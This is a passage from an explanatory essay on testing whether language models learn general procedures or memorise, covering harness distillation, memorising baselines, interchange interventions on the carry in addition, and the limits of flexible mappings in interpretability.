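For this training, Xiaomi builds many small harnesses from interchangeable parts, for coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks. It doesn't use full commercial harnesses because they contain safeguards and long instructions that have no effect on whether the model completes the task, so a reward for completing it gives the model no reason to follow them. Full harnesses also make it harder to tell which of the model's actions earned the reward. Xiaomi hopes the strategies the model learns will transfer to harnesses it hasn't seen, which Le and colleagues failed to find.

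OpenAI trains its models with access to retained reasoning and summaries. Both companies describe training a model to work well inside a harness. Neither describes the further step of training a model to carry out a specialised harness's procedure without the harness.

It is reasonable to suspect that frontier developers do this too, since they have records of models working in elaborate harnesses and the fine-tuning in Harness-Zero is a standard technique. Current models' results are consistent with this but don't confirm it. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.4% of AppWorld scenarios in the minimal harness and 94.6% in the specialised one, a difference of a single scenario. The specialised harness may not have helped because the model had already absorbed such routines, or because it had practised similar tasks. In retrosynthesis, the specialised harness still raised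 the model's score from 50% to 66%. To show that a frontier model had absorbed a harness's procedure, someone would have to compare the versions from before and after the training in the same plain harness, and normally only the developer has both.

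## How to design a test that tells the explanations apart

A high score on one set of problems is compatible with almost any account of how a model works. The accounts differ more over where the model should fail, and over what should happen when someone interferes with it. The table gives the expected result for each, assuming that the problems are otherwise equally hard:

| If the answers come from | Further from the training data | On longer problems | Errors | After altering an internal value | Without the harness, or in another one |
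|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored instances | Accuracy collapses on anything not stored | Accuracy collapses, since few long problems recur | Answers to other stored problems, or guesses | No change, or a switch to another stored answer | Little change |
| Blended neighbours | Accuracy falls steadily | Accuracy falls as similar examples become scarce | Near misses that resemble the answers to similar problems | The whole answer shifts towards that of another problem | Little change |
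| Heuristics | Accuracy holds where the rules work and drops elsewhere | Accuracy drops if length brings in cases the rules miss | Concentrated in certain kinds of problem | One property changes, such as the last digit or the rough size | Little change |
| A general procedure in the weights | Accuracy stays level | Accuracy falls only as slips accumulate or space runs out | Scattered, and more frequent with more steps | The answer changes as the procedure predicts, on new inputs too | Little change, if the basic tools are the same |
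| A procedure supplied by the harness | Accuracy stays level while the harness's method fits the task | Accuracy falls slowly, since each call stays short | Slips within single calls, or tasks the method doesn't suit | Altering a value held by the harness changes the answer as its method predicts | Accuracy falls to what the model can do alone |

No single test is enough to tell the explanations apart. Removing the harness shows how much the system depends on it, but not what kind of knowledge the model has in its weights. Accuracy didn't distinguish the clock networks from the pizza networks. The pattern of errors is often more useful, as with the ignored checks in the chess study.

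Real systems also mix these sources, so it helps to write down the expected results for each kind of problem before the test. This prevents anyone from fitting an explanation to the scores afterwards.

### A baseline that can only memorise

Some results seem to show abstraction only because nobody has checked how a pure memoriser would do on the same test. A recent dispute about verbs is an example.

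In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) examined 450 copies of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design, saved during training. They compared verbs such as "give" and "sell", which can take a recipient after "to", with verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk", which take a place. For each verb, they collected the model's predictions for the word after a phrase like "goes to the". The predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before the predictions for verbs within a class did. In another pair of classes, both differences began at the same time.

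Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns abstract verb classes before it learns how individual verbs are used. They included a memorising baseline, which counted the words that appeared with each verb. In that baseline, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes.

In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) showed that a memoriser can produce either order. They invented 71 verbs in two classes and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words. It shared some of these with every verb, some only with verbs in its own class, and some with at most one other verb. Their learner kept a separate count for each verb, so nothing it learned about one verb affected another, and it couldn't form a class.

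The learner estimated the probability of word t after a verb as:

(count of t + k) / (n + 1,000k)

where n is the number of words it had seen after that verb. The constant k determines how cautious the learner is. Before it has seen anything, every word has a probability of 0.1%. If k is 0.01, a single sighting raises a word to 9.2%. If k is 1, the same sighting raises it only to 0.2%.

When k was 0.1, individual verbs differed first in 98% of runs, and the classes never separated first. At 0.5, each came first in about 40% of runs. At 1, the classes separated first in 70% of runs and individual verbs differed first in 17%. The remaining runs were ties or met neither criterion. A second memoriser used no random sampling and moved smoothly from equal probabilities to the true ones. It separated the classes first in 85% of runs.

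The explanation lies in the simulations' two tests, which come from the GPT-2 study. The test for classes checks whether verbs are consistently further from the other class than from their own, however small the distances. The test for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to exceed a fixed amount. In a cautious learner all the distances grow slowly, so it can pass the test for classes long before it passes the one for individual verbs.

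After this result, the order of the two changes can no longer count as evidence of abstraction by itself. Houghton and Kapatsinski don't claim that GPT-2 memorises, and their result doesn't show that it does. Their verbs are artificial, and they didn't try to reproduce another finding from the GPT-2 study, that the probabilities of typical nouns rose and fell together across the verbs of a class. A test also needs more than one memorising baseline. Jian and Manning ran theirs at a single setting of k, and another setting might have reversed the comparison.

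Calculating the best score a model could get by knowing only the rule also helps. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) does this with an artificial language of 60 words in six groups of ten. A valid string has one word from each of five groups in a fixed order, plus a word from the sixth group at the start or the end. That makes 2 × 10⁶ valid strings, so a model that knows the grammar but remembers no particular string needs log₂(2 × 10⁶), or 20.9 bits, to encode each one. A model that guesses at random needs 35.4 bits. If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits per training string, it must be remembering something about those strings.

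In three small transformers, loss on training strings and new strings fell together towards 20.9 bits. The two larger models later went below 20.9 bits on the training strings and got worse on new ones. The researchers conclude that the models generalised first and memorised later.

A table of which word can follow which would also reach 20.9 bits on new strings, if the training strings covered every pair of neighbouring words. So at the early stage the model could still be relying on remembered pairs, though not on whole remembered strings. A comparison with a memorising baseline would have shown this.

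The same check works for examples in a prompt. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) gave four language models, including GPT-4o, up to 100 examples of each of nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros. On about half of the tasks, the models' average accuracy was lower than that of older methods such as decision trees or nearest neighbours, which labels a new input according to the most similar examples. The average covers several styles of prompt, and the study left out reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. The comparison is still worth copying, because if a model can't beat nearest neighbours, its accuracy is no evidence that it does more than look up similar examples.

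### Swapping the carry between two sums

Evidence from inside a model can be much more specific. In an interchange intervention, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one internal value from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This is the same operation as activation patching, described earlier, but the prediction is stricter because the answer has to change to one particular value.

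*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two and then adds the third. If we run it on 1, 2 and 3 but replace its subtotal with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6, it should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

For column addition, the natural value to swap is the carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use these two sums:

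1. Run the model on 27 + 64. The units add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
2. Run it on 18 + 11. The units add up to 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.
3. Run it on 27 + 64 again, but replace the value that seems to hold the carry with its value from 18 + 11.
4. Compare the answer with the prediction. Without the carry, the tens digit is 2 + 6 = 8, while the units digit is still 1, so column addition predicts 81.

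Other answers would also be informative:

| What the copied value holds | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The carry | 81 |
| The total of the units column | 89 |
| The units digit of the answer | 99 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 21 |
| The whole answer | 29 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 91 |

The choice of the second sum matters. If it were 21 + 64 = 85, copying the carry and copying the tens digit of the answer would both produce 81. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) encountered this problem. With pairs in which only one sum had a carry, the test seemed to locate a carry inside a language model, but it had probably located the tens digit of the answer. With random pairs, where the carry and the tens digit can vary separately, the swap failed completely.

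The usual score, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts. It needs to be compared with a chance level, because a location with no effect would still score about 50%. Two random digits produce a carry 45% of the time, so two random sums have the same carry in about half of cases, and the algorithm then predicts that the swap changes nothing. It is better to report the swaps that should change the answer separately from those that shouldn't.

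Some networks do seem to use a carry when they add. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes transformers that add long numbers, where a carry may have to pass through many columns. In 555555555 + 444444448, it passes through eight columns that each add up to 9. Switching only the carry that decided a digit changed exactly that digit, and control swaps did not have this effect. No single component was necessary, because the networks delivered the carry by more than one route. In language models, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for each digit of the answer, and altering one group changed only its own digit. But the sums in that study never involved a carry, so the results don't show how the digits are connected.

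A failed swap is evidence against only the algorithm the experimenter proposed, because the model may use a different one. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a last digit, so a search for a carry step could fail even though the model gets the answer right.

### Can any network fit any algorithm?

The example treats the carry as a single value that someone can copy, but in practice a model may spread it over thousands of activations. Researchers therefore train a mapping that converts the activations into new coordinates, one of which should behave like the carry. They swap that coordinate and convert the result back into activations.

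The main objection is that the mapping can carry out the algorithm instead of the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions it can match any network to any algorithm. The paper also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On a task about who receives something in a sentence, the swaps had the effect the algorithm predicted 100% of the time.

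A simple mapping that works is better evidence than a complicated one. The same study gives this some support, because simpler mappings were enough for perfect swaps as training progressed. A test could therefore allow only simple mappings, but nobody knows in advance how simple they should be, since models may store some quantities in complicated ways, as they do with the helix for numbers.

Simple mappings can also give misleading results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. They could not find it using plain rotations of the activations. A slightly more flexible linear mapping passed the swap test, but when they deleted the two dimensions it had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions.

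The mapping had apparently joined two directions that the model doesn't normally connect. One separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other raises or lowers the answer. Copying a value along the joined direction changes the answer by ten, as if the model used a carry. But the researchers could also use the same signal to change answers by other amounts, which column addition would never do.

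The researchers are cautious about the deletion result because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and Llama could still represent the carry in a form that their mapping can't capture. They also summarise an earlier exchange about a similar technique. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap alone doesn't make a finding false.

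Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the most useful reply. They accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits. But they argue that such a fit explains something only if it helps predict what the network will do on untested inputs. If a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, we might explain this by supposing that the child has a general idea of sameness. That explanation predicts that the child can also judge whether two arrows match, and a failure would count against it.

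A flexible mapping can memorise, just as a model can, so it needs similar precautions. The experimenter can fit it on some sums and test it on others with larger numbers. Fitting it to a network with random weights shows how well it does when the network has learned nothing, and fitting it to a deliberately false algorithm shows whether it would match any algorithm. Deleting the part of the model that the mapping identifies then tests whether the model can do the sums without it.

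### Crossing the model, the harness and the task

An experiment on harness distillation can use the same principles. It compares a model before and after training on a harness's records, with and without the harness, and on familiar and unfamiliar families of tasks, which makes eight combinations.

Suppose a harness helps a model compare invoices with payments. It makes the model match entries by reference number, mark each matched payment, and report whatever is left over. The model then trains on records of its successful attempts. The familiar test tasks use new sets of invoices and payments. The unfamiliar ones use hospital bookings and attendance lists, where the wording and layout differ but the same procedure works.

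All the figures in this table are invented. They show the share of tasks solved, with two possible results for the trained model:

| | Familiar, with harness | Familiar, without | Unfamiliar, with harness | Unfamiliar, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 68% | 28% |
| After training, if it learned the procedure | 74% | 68% | 71% | 62% |
| After training, if it remembered cases | 74% | 68% | 67% | 31% |

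On familiar tasks, the retained share is 95% whether the model learned the procedure or remembered cases, so a developer who tested only those tasks couldn't tell which it had done. On unfamiliar tasks, the retained share is 85% if the model learned the procedure and 8% if it remembered cases.

The scores with the harness rule out other explanations for a failure. The untrained model scores 68% on unfamiliar tasks with the harness, so the harness's procedure works on those tasks and could transfer to them. The trained model scores 67%, so training hasn't damaged its general abilities. If that score had also fallen to 35%, we could infer little about what the model had learned from its 31% without the harness.

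With 200 tasks in each combination, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two scores is about 9 points. That is small enough to tell 62% from 31%, but not 31% from 28%. Several unfamiliar families are better than one large one, because a shortcut might work on one family by chance. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the result depends on luck.

The test should also include a memorising baseline, such as a system that finds the most similar training record for each new task and adapts that record's actions. If this baseline solved 60% of the hospital tasks, a trained model's 62% would be no evidence that it had learned a procedure, because the tasks would be too close to the training data. Another useful comparison, as in the Harness-Zero study, is a model that practised the same invoice tasks without the harness.

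Even a model that clearly succeeds on unfamiliar tasks could be using a heuristic that happens to work on both families. Longer lists would help to expose such a heuristic, as would a family of tasks that looks familiar but needs a different method, such as matching payments that each cover several invoices. A model that still matches each payment to a single invoice has learned a routine but not when to use it.

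The experimenter should also replace the harness with an unfamiliar one that offers the same basic tools. A procedure stored in the weights should still work. Finally, the experimenter could use an interchange intervention to change the model's internal record of a payment from used to unused. The model should then match that payment a second time or list it as left over, and the rest of its answer should stay the same.

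### What outsiders can't do with frontier models

Anyone with access to a frontier model can vary the length of the problems, study the errors and write new families of tasks. They can usually remove or replace the harness too, although a company's service may keep some features switched on. If the model keeps visible notes, they can also change a note partway through a task and check whether the answer changes to match. This is an interchange intervention on the context instead of the weights, and it is harder to interpret because the model may recheck the original data and correct the note, or rely on private reasoning that outsiders can't edit.

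Other parts need information that developers of frontier models normally keep private:

- Calling a task unfamiliar with confidence requires a search of the training data.
- A realistic memorising baseline needs the records that the model trained on.
- Comparing the model before and after harness training needs both sets of weights, or at least a way to run them.
- Swapping or deleting internal values requires access to the activations.

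Jian and Manning could trace GPT-2's learning because its training text and the copies saved during training are public. Researchers can run the whole crossed experiment on an open model they train themselves, but the result may not hold for a much larger model with a different training history.

A developer could close much of this gap without releasing any weights. An outside group could write the unfamiliar tasks and keep them secret until training ends. The developer would then run the earlier and later versions of the model on them, with and without the harness, and publish all the scores. The outside group would still have to trust the developer's account of what else changed between the two versions.
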